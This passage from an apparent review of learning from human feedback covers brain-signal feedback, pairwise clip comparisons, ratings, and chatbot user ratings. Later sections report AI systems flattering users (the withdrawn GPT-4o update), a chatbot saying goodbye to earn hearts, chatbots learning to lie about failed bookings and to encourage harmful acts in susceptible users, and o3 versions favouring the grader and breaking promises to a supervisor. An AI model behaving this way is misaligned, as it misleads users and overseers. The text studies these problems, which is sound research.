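*An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026) used 21 people's recordings from the robot task to help train a simulated arm. Adding the decoded signal to the reward made little or no difference. Adding it to the estimated action values improved learning the most. Changing action values had also worked better than changing the reward in TAMER+RL. The benefit shrank when the researchers deliberately corrupted the decoded signal, which is good evidence that the signal was helping. The signal helped only near the start of training.

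The decoder had learned to recognize when the robot's action differed from a near-optimal policy, not when the person disapproved. If someone had preferred a slower, more careful movement, its label in the training data would still have depended on that policy. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest finding labels that reflect people's own preferences.

### Calibration and consent

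People must spend time on calibration before they can give this supposedly effortless feedback. Iturrate and colleagues needed an average of 25 minutes for each person in each experiment, and sometimes 45. Reusing a classifier from another task can reduce this time. Xu and colleagues trained one on a game of catching eggs and applied it to the maze without changes. It had a 0.81 probability of giving a randomly chosen mistake a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct move, compared with 0.89 for a classifier trained on the maze itself. Starting from other people's data can also help. In the 2025 fNIRS study, adjusting a shared model with a small sample from each new person raised F1 scores by 17% for two levels of performance and 41% for three.

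Equipment is another obstacle. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) points out that earlier systems need live EEG even after training, and that an error-related potential appears only after the mistake, which is a serious limitation for a car. The review *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* found 13 relevant studies, all done in laboratories.

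The problem of consent is harder to solve by technical means. A trainer can decide not to press a key, but people can't easily stop frowning, and an error-related potential is involuntary. People know when they are wearing electrodes, but a camera can record their faces without their noticing. Cui and colleagues warn that companies could use such recordings to infer people's beliefs about sensitive topics, or to make advertisements and political messages more persuasive.

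Cui and colleagues' participants agreed to be recorded, but they weren't told the purpose of the recordings before the sessions, so that they wouldn't try to influence the agent. They learned more about the study afterwards. A company could not reasonably withhold this information from users of a commercial product, and users who knew that a robot was learning from their faces might start to perform for it. Cui and colleagues mention the danger of someone deliberately misleading a hospital robot that has to move safely around other people.

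Janssens and colleagues recommend designing conversations so that the robot prompts people for feedback where it needs it. People could then choose what to tell the robot, but giving feedback would again take some effort.

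## Why deep reinforcement learning moved to pairwise comparisons

A trainer can watch everything a TAMER agent does because the agent learns within minutes. Deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by trial and error, can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) dealt with this by having people compare short recorded clips of an agent's behaviour. It used the comparisons to train a reward model, and the agent then learned from the model's predictions without anyone watching.

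### From two clips to a reward

Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates its policy to maximize the reward that the model predicts.
2. The system picks pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person chooses the better clip, calls it a tie or answers "can't tell".
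3. The reward model learns to predict the person's choices.

The person never gives a number, so the system has to find rewards that would explain the choices. The model predicts a reward for every step of a clip and adds them up. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, turns the totals for the two clips, R₁ and R₂, into the probability that the person prefers the first:

P(first clip preferred) = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

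If the totals are 2 and 1, the probability is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Totals of 12 and 11 give the same answer, because only the difference matters. In chess, the gap between two players' Elo ratings similarly gives the probability that one beats the other.

Training makes the choices people made more probable under the model. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second, so a less probable choice produces a larger loss. People sometimes make mistakes even when the difference is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that an answer was random. This lowers the 73% to 71% and keeps every prediction below 95%.

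To save human effort, they trained three reward models on different random samples of the comparisons and showed people the pairs on which the three disagreed most. In some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

The agent treats the predictions as ordinary reward and tries to accumulate it over a long horizon, with a discount factor of 0.99 in Atari games and 0.995 in robot tasks. TAMER, by contrast, considers only the next action.

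### Robots, Atari games and backflips

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. They hid the reward function from the agent and blacked out the score on the game screen. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task, and for Atari they first played the game for five minutes. The contractors averaged three to five seconds per comparison, and the human work took between 30 minutes and five hours.

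With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient to just as efficient as those of a program that always preferred the clip with more true reward. In one task, with a four-legged robot called Ant, people did better than the program. The researchers had asked them to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to be a useful intermediate goal.

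The Atari results, from 5,500 human comparisons per game, were more mixed. The agent failed to get past the first level of *Q\*bert*, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. In the racing game *Enduro*, an agent rarely overtakes another car by chance, so the game's own reward gives it little to learn from. The contractors tended to prefer any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their comparisons beat one trained on the game's score with the same kind of algorithm.

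The researchers then taught behaviours for which nobody had written a reward function, making the comparisons themselves. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg after 800 comparisons, and an *Enduro* car learned to stay level with other cars after about 1,300. In the main experiments, each curve for human feedback comes from a single run, so it is unclear how much the results would vary with other people.

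Christiano and colleagues estimated that training an Atari agent cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage. With the two costs this close, the researchers saw less to gain from reducing the amount of feedback further.

### When feedback came only at the start

In one variation, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, using the program in place of people. The reward model then captured only part of the true reward, and agents that maximized it sometimes behaved strangely. In *Pong*, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept up extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

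The early clips come from an agent that plays badly, so they probably show many lost points and few good attacks. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that the model was not trained to score. New comparisons can correct the model there, but only if someone keeps supplying them. In the main experiments, the researchers therefore spread the comparisons over all of training, with more at the start. For Atari, they also trained the model on only the latest 3,000 answers, so that new judgements carried enough weight.

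The agent played endless volleys because an incomplete reward model rated them too highly. The volleys resemble a positive circuit, but generous praise didn't cause them, since the program gave no praise. Recorded clips let people judge behaviour after it happens, but they still have to judge it while the agent is learning.

### How strong were the reasons for the change?

Four reasons favour comparing clips over sending live reward, and the evidence for them varies.

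| Reason | Argued or measured |
|---|---|
| Deep agents need more practice than a person can watch | Measured |
| People can judge clips later | Argued; the method worked, but nobody compared it with live feedback on these tasks |
| Scores drift over time | Measured in later studies, though without a test of whether comparisons drift less |
| People give comparisons more consistently than scores | Argued from the researchers' experience, without figures |

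The first reason is the strongest. The Atari agents trained for 50 million steps, or about 930 hours of play at 15 steps a second. The clips in 5,500 comparisons total about five hours, just over half a percent of that time. This is a reason to learn a reward model, but it doesn't favor comparisons over scores, because a reward model can learn from either. TAMER's reward model had already learned from key presses.

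Recorded clips also avoid the problem of reaction time, because each answer refers to a specific stretch of behaviour. The system still has to divide the answer among all the steps in the clip, 25 of them in Atari. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips gave the model more information per clip but less per frame. People needed some time to understand even a very short clip, so the researchers looked for the shortest length at which this no longer took up most of the time spent evaluating it.

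Only the last two reasons favour comparisons over scores. Christiano and colleagues wrote that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons, especially in the robot tasks, but in their experiment comparing the two formats, a program rather than a person supplied either comparisons or the exact total reward for each clip. Comparisons worked much better in the robot tasks, probably because the totals varied so much in size that they were hard to predict. In Atari, where the researchers had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither format was consistently better. So comparisons can be easier for an algorithm to learn from even when the scores contain no human error.

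### The constant that comparisons leave open

If the reward model adds the same constant to its prediction for every step, the totals of two equally long clips rise by the same amount. Their difference and the predicted preference don't change, so the comparisons can't determine that constant.

Suppose people compare two ten-step clips of a robot in a maze. The first clip has eight steps towards the water and two back, and the second has five of each. The two reward models below both predict a 95% chance that a person prefers the first clip.

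| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for a step towards the water | −1 | +1 |
| Reward for a step back | −2 | 0 |
| Total for the first clip | −12 | 8 |
| Total for the second clip | −15 | 5 |
| Best policy if the episode ends at the water (γ = 1) | Go straight to the water | Go back and forth forever |

Model B adds 2 to Model A's reward at every step, which is enough to create a positive circuit. Model A has the opposite weakness. If the maze also contained a pit that ended the episode and was closer than the water, the robot might do best by jumping in. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proves more generally that when episodes can differ in length, even unlimited comparisons based on total reward may not identify a reward function whose best policy is the right one.

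Christiano and colleagues avoided this by hiding or removing the ends of episodes. In Atari, the game still restarted after the player died, but the agent received no signal that an episode had ended, so it learned as if it were playing one continuous game. In the robot tasks, episodes no longer ended when the robot fell over. Instead, the hidden reward included a penalty for falling, which the agent had to learn about from the comparisons.

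Their stated reason was that endings reveal information about the task. A robot that earns a positive reward on every step until it falls will learn to stay up even if nobody tells it that falling is bad. The change also made the constant harmless, because adding the same amount to the reward at every step of a continuing task does not change the best policy. Knox and Stone had tested essentially the same remedy in their maze.

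The researchers could then choose the level and scale of the rewards for convenience. They shifted the predicted rewards to a mean of zero and scaled them to a standard deviation of 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. The shift could have created positive circuits if the episodes had kept their endings.

### What people judge when they compare

The Bradley–Terry formula above assumes that people prefer the clip with more reward in it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposes that they prefer the clip with better decisions. It measures this by regret, which is how much return the agent gives up by departing from the best policy:

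regret = sum over the clip of [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)]

The stars mean that the values assume the best possible behaviour afterwards. For example, suppose a robot gets a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another, two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. The first clip has a regret of 0. Knox and colleagues put the regret of the second at 4, because the robot has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. Using regret instead of reward in the formula gives a 98% chance that people prefer the first clip.

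When researchers collected people's preferences in a grid world, regret predicted those preferences better than total reward did, and the policies learned using regret matched the intended task better. In theory, enough regret-based comparisons also identify a reward function whose optimal policies are correct, including in tasks that end. But interpreting preferences this way assumes that people can recognize good decisions, which is less likely when they don't know the task well.

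Instructions can influence which kind of judgement people give. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, which pushes people towards judging outcomes. Someone who follows these instructions strictly would not penalize a car for speeding towards a wall it hasn't hit yet.

Regret resembles the advantage in COACH, but COACH assumes that people compare an action with what the agent usually does, while regret compares it with the best the agent could do. A designer who switches to comparisons therefore still has to decide what a person's judgement refers to.

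### How much scores drift

Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, measured how consistently people score the same behaviour. Ninety online workers watched 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half the workers rated each clip as good or bad, and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. The researchers did not tell the workers that the second hundred clips were identical to the first.

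| Type of feedback | Same answer the second time |
|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% |
| Score from 0 to 10, exact match | 25.2% |
| Score from 0 to 10, within 1 point | 58.2% |
| Score from 0 to 10, within 2 points | 77.7% |

Scores look as consistent as good-or-bad labels when two scores within two points of each other count as a match. The comparison is fair to labels because someone answering at random would repeat a label half the time, but would land within two points of an earlier score only about 40% of the time.

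People's standards also shifted. For 74 of the 90 workers, the average differed between the two halves by more than 0.5 for scores or 0.05 for labels, and it rose for 48 of them. After correction for multiple tests, 27 of the 45 people giving scores had changed significantly, compared with 15 of the 45 giving labels. Since the clips were the same, an improving robot can't have caused the change. Some of the drift in live training may therefore be unrelated to the agent's progress.

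Yu and colleagues then built a filter called STEADY, which sorts a person's scores into favourable and unfavourable groups as they arrive and weights each score by how clearly it belongs to its group. They trained one TAMER agent on each person's feedback. In a task worth at most 14 points, agents trained on filtered scores averaged 4.22 points more than those trained on good-or-bad labels and 5.12 more than those trained on raw scores. The scores thus contained useful information that the labels lacked, but without filtering they worked slightly worse than labels. None of the workers compared pairs of clips, so the study doesn't show whether comparisons would have been steadier.

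Showing people their earlier answers may also reduce drift. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023), the interface showed each person four runs they had already scored and let them revise those scores. About 300 scores were enough to train a good policy for pressing a button in simulation, although only a few people took part.

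A comparison can also include a score. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) let people use a slider to show how strongly they preferred one robot trajectory to another. Learning was better with the slider than with a plain choice, in both simulations and a user study. People found plain choices slightly easier, and they didn't find the slider more expressive.

### GUIDE and Pref-GUIDE

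Comparing clips is awkward when a person wants to influence an agent while it is acting, so Zhang and colleagues kept live scores in GUIDE, which adds them to the environment reward. The trainer's mouse always indicates some value, so every step gets a score. To allow for reaction time, GUIDE shifts the scores back by two seconds in bowling and by one second in the two maze games. The 50 participants each gave ten minutes of feedback, and a model of their scores then supplied the feedback for another ten. In the mazes, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than the same learning algorithm achieved without human feedback, and it reached that algorithm's level in half the training time. In bowling, the advantage was slight.

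The maze games happened to protect GUIDE against positive circuits, which seem likely when live scores are treated as reward with a discount factor of 0.99. The environment subtracted 1 point per step, and a trainer's score could not exceed +1, so even constant approval couldn't raise a step's total above 0 until the agent reached its target. Episodes also stopped after 15 seconds. A designer who used GUIDE without a time penalty could not count on the same protection.

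*Pref-GUIDE* reused the scores from these 50 people but changed how the system learns from them after the trainer leaves. It assumes that a trainer's standard stays about the same for five seconds, so it compares scores only within five-second windows. Each window contains ten scores, which make 45 pairs. If two scores differ by less than 5% of the range, or 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, the pair counts as a tie. Otherwise, the behaviour with the higher score is preferred. A reward model then learns from the pairs using the Bradley–Terry formula.

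Suppose a trainer scores exploration 0.8 in the first minute and 0.1 in the ninth, because by then the agent should be heading for the treasure. A model that predicts scores has to fit both numbers. *Pref-GUIDE* instead learns whether exploring was better than, worse than or tied with what the agent did a few seconds before or after, so it never compares the two scores directly. In tests, removing either the short comparison window or the allowance for ties reduced performance.

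| Trainers | How Pref-GUIDE did with one reward model per person |
|---|---|
| The 15 with the best scores on cognitive tests | Better than GUIDE in all three games |
| All 50 | Slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure game |

Converting scores into comparisons can correct a shifting standard, but not careless or mistaken feedback. A second version lets the models of all 50 people vote on each pair and uses the share of votes as the label. This version did best in every game, whether the agents came from the top 15 trainers or from all 50. In the mazes, it also beat a detailed reward function that experts had designed. Voting makes sense here because everyone had the same task. If people wanted different things, as Cobot's users did, voting could replace their preferences with those of the majority.

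### Ratings for whole clips

A rating labels a single clip, for example as "bad", "neutral" or "good". Supporters of ratings point out that a choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information and can't show that both are poor. A rating on a five-level scale can carry up to 2.3 bits if the person uses all the levels equally often.

In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023), 20 participants each spent 30 minutes rating clips of one simulated robot and 30 minutes comparing pairs of clips, in random order. They averaged 14.03 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons, and found comparing more demanding and more discouraging. They showed no overall preference when asked which format they liked more.

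People judged 17.4 clips a minute when comparing, because each comparison covers two clips, and 14.03 when rating. The extra time each comparison takes is therefore less of a disadvantage than it looks. More importantly, agents trained with ratings learned about as well in the same half hour as those trained with comparisons, or better, although only seven people trained each of the two robots whose performance the researchers could score. The ratings had just two levels, so finer distinctions can't explain this result. In a separate test, one of the researchers got better results with three to seven levels than with two or eight.

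White and colleagues also had to allow for generous raters. Their method sorts the clips by predicted total reward and sets the boundaries between levels so that each level holds as many clips as the person put there. If someone rates 80% of clips as good, only the 20% with the lowest totals count as bad.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, January 2026) introduced R4, which doesn't need these boundaries. R4 takes one clip from each rating level, ranks the clips by predicted total and compares the ranks with the ratings. If three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 but the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is the average squared difference, (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67. Two clips with the same rating can have quite different predicted totals, as long as both rank correctly against clips from other levels.

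R4 was tested against three comparison-based methods and White and colleagues' method on six robot tasks with simulated feedback. It learned faster than the other methods in three tasks and reached higher final performance in four. Each method received the same number of answers, but each comparison involves two clips, so a person using the comparison-based methods would have had to watch twice as many.

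Kharyal and colleagues also recruited eight people, who gave 100 ratings for one or both of two robot tasks. Participants chose how many rating levels to use, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12. R4 did better than White and colleagues' method with these ratings (p < 0.006), and participants reported a low workload, averaging 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. They did not compare pairs of clips, so the evidence for R4's advantage over comparisons comes from simulated feedback. Tests with people are often missing in this field. According to a review that Kharyal and colleagues cite, fewer than half of the preference-based algorithms published from 2012 to 2024 had been tested on anyone other than the researchers themselves.

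### Where scores, ratings and comparisons stand

Comparisons remain the most widely used format, and developers also use them to train language models. But the claim that people find them easier has not held up well. Participants in White and colleagues' study tried both and found ratings quicker and less tiring, and the agents trained on ratings were no worse. Ratings are a reasonable alternative for recorded clips, though larger studies with human raters would strengthen the case. Live scores are still useful when a person wants to guide an agent as it learns, particularly when the scores can supplement an environment reward.

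Other kinds of feedback may be more efficient than any of these. In Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues' *CueLearner* (2025), the trainer says how an action should change, such as "more to the left". In simulation, learning from these corrections took about a fifth as many labels as learning from scored actions in a billiards game, and nearly a tenth as many in a navigation task. The trainers in these comparisons were programs that always had access to the better direction.

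The methods that got the most out of scores and ratings relied less on their absolute level. STEADY sorts scores into groups, *Pref-GUIDE* compares them with their neighbours, and R4 uses only the order of the ratings. This makes them less sensitive to trainers who are generous or whose standards drift, but the agent can't tell from a rating of "good" whether to prolong an episode. For clips of equal length, adding a constant to the reward at every step changes neither the ranks in R4 nor the predicted ratings in White and colleagues' method. Anyone using either method for a task that ends still has to turn the task into a continuing one or decide separately what finishing is worth.

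## Ratings from chatbot users and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

Companies usually train chatbots on judgements from paid raters, but ChatGPT users can also rate replies as they read them. They give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, much as Kermitbot's trainers pressed a key for reward or punishment. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the language model then behind ChatGPT, whose training used these ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have.

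### What changed and what the tests missed

OpenAI gave its account in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April 2025 and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May. It had finished releasing the update by Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Besides flattering people, the withdrawn model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

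During reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals measure things like whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update changed how OpenAI used feedback, memory of the user and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

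OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It hasn't published the weights, but an invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction 1 point above a reply that agrees with the user's mistake, while the thumbs signal scores the agreeing reply 2 points higher. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the correction scores higher overall by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. At 40%, the agreeing reply scores higher by 0.2 points, even though each signal's scores are unchanged.

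OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good before the launch, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and launched the model because users seemed to like it. OpenAI's A/B tests include thumbs ratings, so if users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will also do well in those tests.

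Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block launches over personality or honesty problems, even when A/B test results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates. In its first post, OpenAI had also said it planned to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily when using feedback.

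### How firmly OpenAI named the cause

In the first post, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its more cautious "early assessment" in the second post was that the changes to feedback, memory and data may each have contributed, and that user ratings "likely" amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

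Neither post reports training the same model with and without the thumbs signal, which would show how much the signal contributed to the problem. The posts also leave unclear how new the signal was. The first describes thumbs ratings as an established part of training, while the second says the update introduced an additional signal based on them. OpenAI claimed only that thumbs ratings probably contributed, not that they were the sole or main cause.

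### Chatbot users and live trainers

OpenAI gives no figures for how often people rate replies. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives them for Meta's chatbot, where users can react to a message with a heart, called a Love reaction.

| | Live training | Ratings from chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the signal | Usually one person watching one agent | Many users, whose ratings train a shared model |
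| How often | More than one signal a second with Deep TAMER | A heart on about one message in 1,000 at Meta |
| How positively | 45 of Knox and Stone's 46 trainers gave more reward than punishment | Hearts are only positive; thumbs go both ways, but OpenAI gives no ratio |
| How far ahead the learner plans | One action with TAMER, many with VI-TAMER | Usually one reply |
| What the person wants | To teach a task | To get help or company, or to end a chat politely |

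Cobot is the closest precedent, since its users had come to LambdaMOO to talk and gave feedback on about one in twenty of its actions. But Cobot learned a separate policy for each user, so that the most active ones wouldn't determine how it behaved with everyone. With a shared model, the few people who rate replies can influence what everyone else gets. *Constraining Participation* (2024), which draws on a survey of ChatGPT users who had submitted feedback, examines how the design of the feedback features amplifies some perspectives and marginalizes others.

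Users also can't correct the model immediately, as a live trainer can. Kermitbot's trainers punished more when their robots went in circles, because they could see the behaviour and respond within seconds. A thumbs-down affects the model only if the company later trains on it and releases a new version, which may go to different users.

### A chatbot that learned to say goodbye

Han and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a message would receive a heart. They labelled messages 1 if they had a heart and 0 if they didn't, so a lack of feedback counted against a reply, as it had with Cobot. They then used the model's predictions as a reward, alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety, and tested three versions of the chatbot on real users, with at least a million prompts per version.

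| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase was from about 1,000 hearts per million messages to 1,280. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual company. The model that predicted users' hearts was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes penalized appropriate refusals.

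People often use a heart to close a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight learned to exploit this. When a user typed gibberish, it said goodbye, then did so again after the next message. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

Saying goodbye to earn hearts is the opposite of what Kermitbot did when it circled to avoid finishing, probably because the two systems counted reward over different lengths of time. Suppose an ordinary reply has a 0.1% chance of getting a heart, a goodbye has a 0.2% chance, and the conversation could otherwise run for six more ordinary replies. If a model is scored on one reply at a time, saying goodbye scores better. If hearts are added up over the whole conversation, carrying on earns an expected 0.006 hearts and saying goodbye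 earns 0.002, so keeping the user talking scores better.

### Training on simulated thumbs

About six months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examined more harmful ways of winning users' approval. The researchers started with a small version of Llama 3 that already had safety training. A language model played the users and rated the chatbot's replies. The researchers then used the conversations with especially good or bad ratings to train the chatbot, making the approved replies more likely and the others less likely, and repeated the process.

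In one setting, users talked about wanting to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs, and approved when the chatbot encouraged them, so it learned to do that. In another, a booking tool failed without the user seeing, and users gave poor ratings if the chatbot admitted the error. It learned to claim that the booking had gone through. When Williams and colleagues used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of making them.

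In a later experiment in the first setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The conversations included background details about each user, and the chatbot learned to encourage the susceptible users while giving the others appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this chatbot and the original model.

The simulated users approved of harmful responses because the researchers had told them to, so the experiment doesn't show how common such users are. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority would be enough to cause harm. Their results show that average scores can hide this harm, which matters because OpenAI relied on totals from an A/B test.

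### Whether people's judgements favour flattery

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined whether people preferred replies that agreed with the user in three collections of human comparisons. A language model scored how much each reply agreed with the user and judged whether the user's claim was valid. Each figure below is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

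| Dataset | Who judged | All claims, percentage points | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Overall, the preference for agreement is weak, and much of it is for agreeing with valid claims, which is the right response. But Chatbot Arena's voters, who most resemble users giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, clearly favoured agreement when someone was wrong about a moral or personal matter. This pattern fits OpenAI's remark that user feedback can "sometimes" favour agreeable replies better than it fits the idea that people always reward flattery.

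Training can also enlarge a small preference. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse a standard form of training in which the chance of a reply becomes proportional to

original chance × exp(β × reward)

where β is the strength of the optimization. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time, and its learned reward is 0.5 for agreeing and 0 for correcting. At β = 1, it agrees 0.3 × 1.65 / (0.3 × 1.65 + 0.7) = 41% of the time, and at β = 4 it does so 76% of the time. If it had originally agreed only once in a thousand replies, the same reward at β = 4 would raise this to about 0.7%. The size of the effect thus depends on what the model did before anyone trained it on preferences.

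Two studies from late 2026 suggest that models already have much of this tendency before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open families of models after each stage of training. Once the models had learned from general text and then from example replies, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

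Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, examined 13 model versions from five lineages. They found that models trained only on general text rarely dropped a correct answer when a user objected, while every later version did. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that even the earliest models often gave in. Both studies found that the behaviour can appear before preference training.

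A friendly style may be enough to cause some sycophancy. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), training for warmth raised the rate of incorrect answers by 7.6 percentage points on the original questions and by 11.0 points when the user stated a belief. Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a matching profile of the user just before the question, which raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points across 14 models. This gives some support to OpenAI's suspicion that memory contributes to sycophancy.

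Thumbs ratings could still have been a cause of the GPT-4o failure. Yang and colleagues tested preference training on prepared datasets, and a new reward signal from a live product could have a larger effect. But removing the thumbs signal would probably leave some sycophancy.

### Models that side with the grader

A sufficiently capable model may also learn what its reward comes from and try to satisfy that source directly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points in a reinforcement learning run for capabilities, with no safety training. The grader here was an automated program that scored code.

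A model trying to please its grader acts the same as one trying to help its user whenever the grader and user want the same thing. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues trained one copy of each model version on invented documents stating that the grader rewarded single quotation marks in code while users preferred double ones. They trained a second copy on documents stating the reverse. If the first copy then used single quotation marks more often than the second, that version was following the grader.

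Later versions sided more with the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks and three matters of style. Their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so they hadn't simply become more responsive to any authority. The trend toward the grader was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed in the other two.

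In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but it could finish the task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Documents say the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents. Documents saying that the grader rewarded honesty therefore made it behave much better, but the improvement depended on its beliefs about what would earn reward. The study gave the models false beliefs and used versions without safety training, so these rates don't apply to the o3 that OpenAI released.

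The result doesn't explain GPT-4o's flattery either, since these models favored the grader over users. When thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are part of the reward, the user is one of the graders, and a model that seeks approval can look helpful until what the user likes differs from what is good for them. A TAMER agent can also exploit a trainer's rewards, but it has no beliefs about the trainer that an experimenter could change.

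### When comparisons are mistaken for reward

Paid raters usually compare replies, and this raises the question of what the resulting scores mean. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox and colleagues start from the idea that people prefer behaviour that falls less far short of the best available. A model fitted to such preferences with the usual Bradley–Terry formula then learns an approximation of the optimal advantage:

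A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

This advantage is measured against the best policy, unlike COACH's, so the best action in every state scores 0 and any worse action scores below 0.

If the scores are exact, treating them as reward does no harm. No policy's scores can total more than 0, and an agent reaches 0 only by taking a best action every time, whatever the discount factor. The scores also speed up learning, because the agent doesn't have to wait for a later reward to find out whether it chose well. But comparisons can't rule out a constant added to every score, so the fitted scores for the best actions may not be 0.

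Suppose a user needs help with a broken printer. The chatbot must ask one question before it can give the solution, which ends the conversation. The solution is worth 3, and each reply subtracts 1 for the user's time. Asking the question and giving the solution both have an optimal advantage of 0. Small talk wastes a reply and scores −1, while saying goodbye at the start gives up on the problem and scores −2. The table shows the total scores at γ = 1 for three error constants.

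| Constant added to each score | Question, then solution | Five rounds of small talk, then question and solution | Immediate goodbye |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 | −2 |
| +1.5 | 3 | 5.5 | −0.5 |
| −3 | −6 | −26 | −5 |

With +1.5, the chatbot does best by stalling, and more small talk would raise the total further. With −3, it does best by leaving. In all three cases, the question scores higher than any other first reply, so a chatbot that picks the best-scoring reply and ignores later scores always asks the question.

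Developers of ChatGPT and similar systems have trained them in roughly this way, treating each reply as a complete task with γ = 0. Knox and colleagues point out that this is hard to justify if the scores are rewards, because later turns in the conversation should also count. If the scores are optimal advantages, γ = 0 is the right choice, because the scores already take later consequences into account. The model still writes its reply one word or part of a word at a time, but the user responds only to the complete reply, so these smaller steps don't alter the argument.

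Scoring whole replies keeps a wrong constant in the reward from giving the learner an incentive to stall or leave early. It doesn't help if the rater misjudges which reply is best. As with TAMER, the learner can safely be myopic only if the person looks ahead, and someone who gives a thumbs-up to pleasant but bad advice hasn't looked ahead. OpenAI described this problem when it complained about short-term feedback. Meta's chatbot had the same problem when it said goodbye too early, since a heart reflects how a message felt at that moment.

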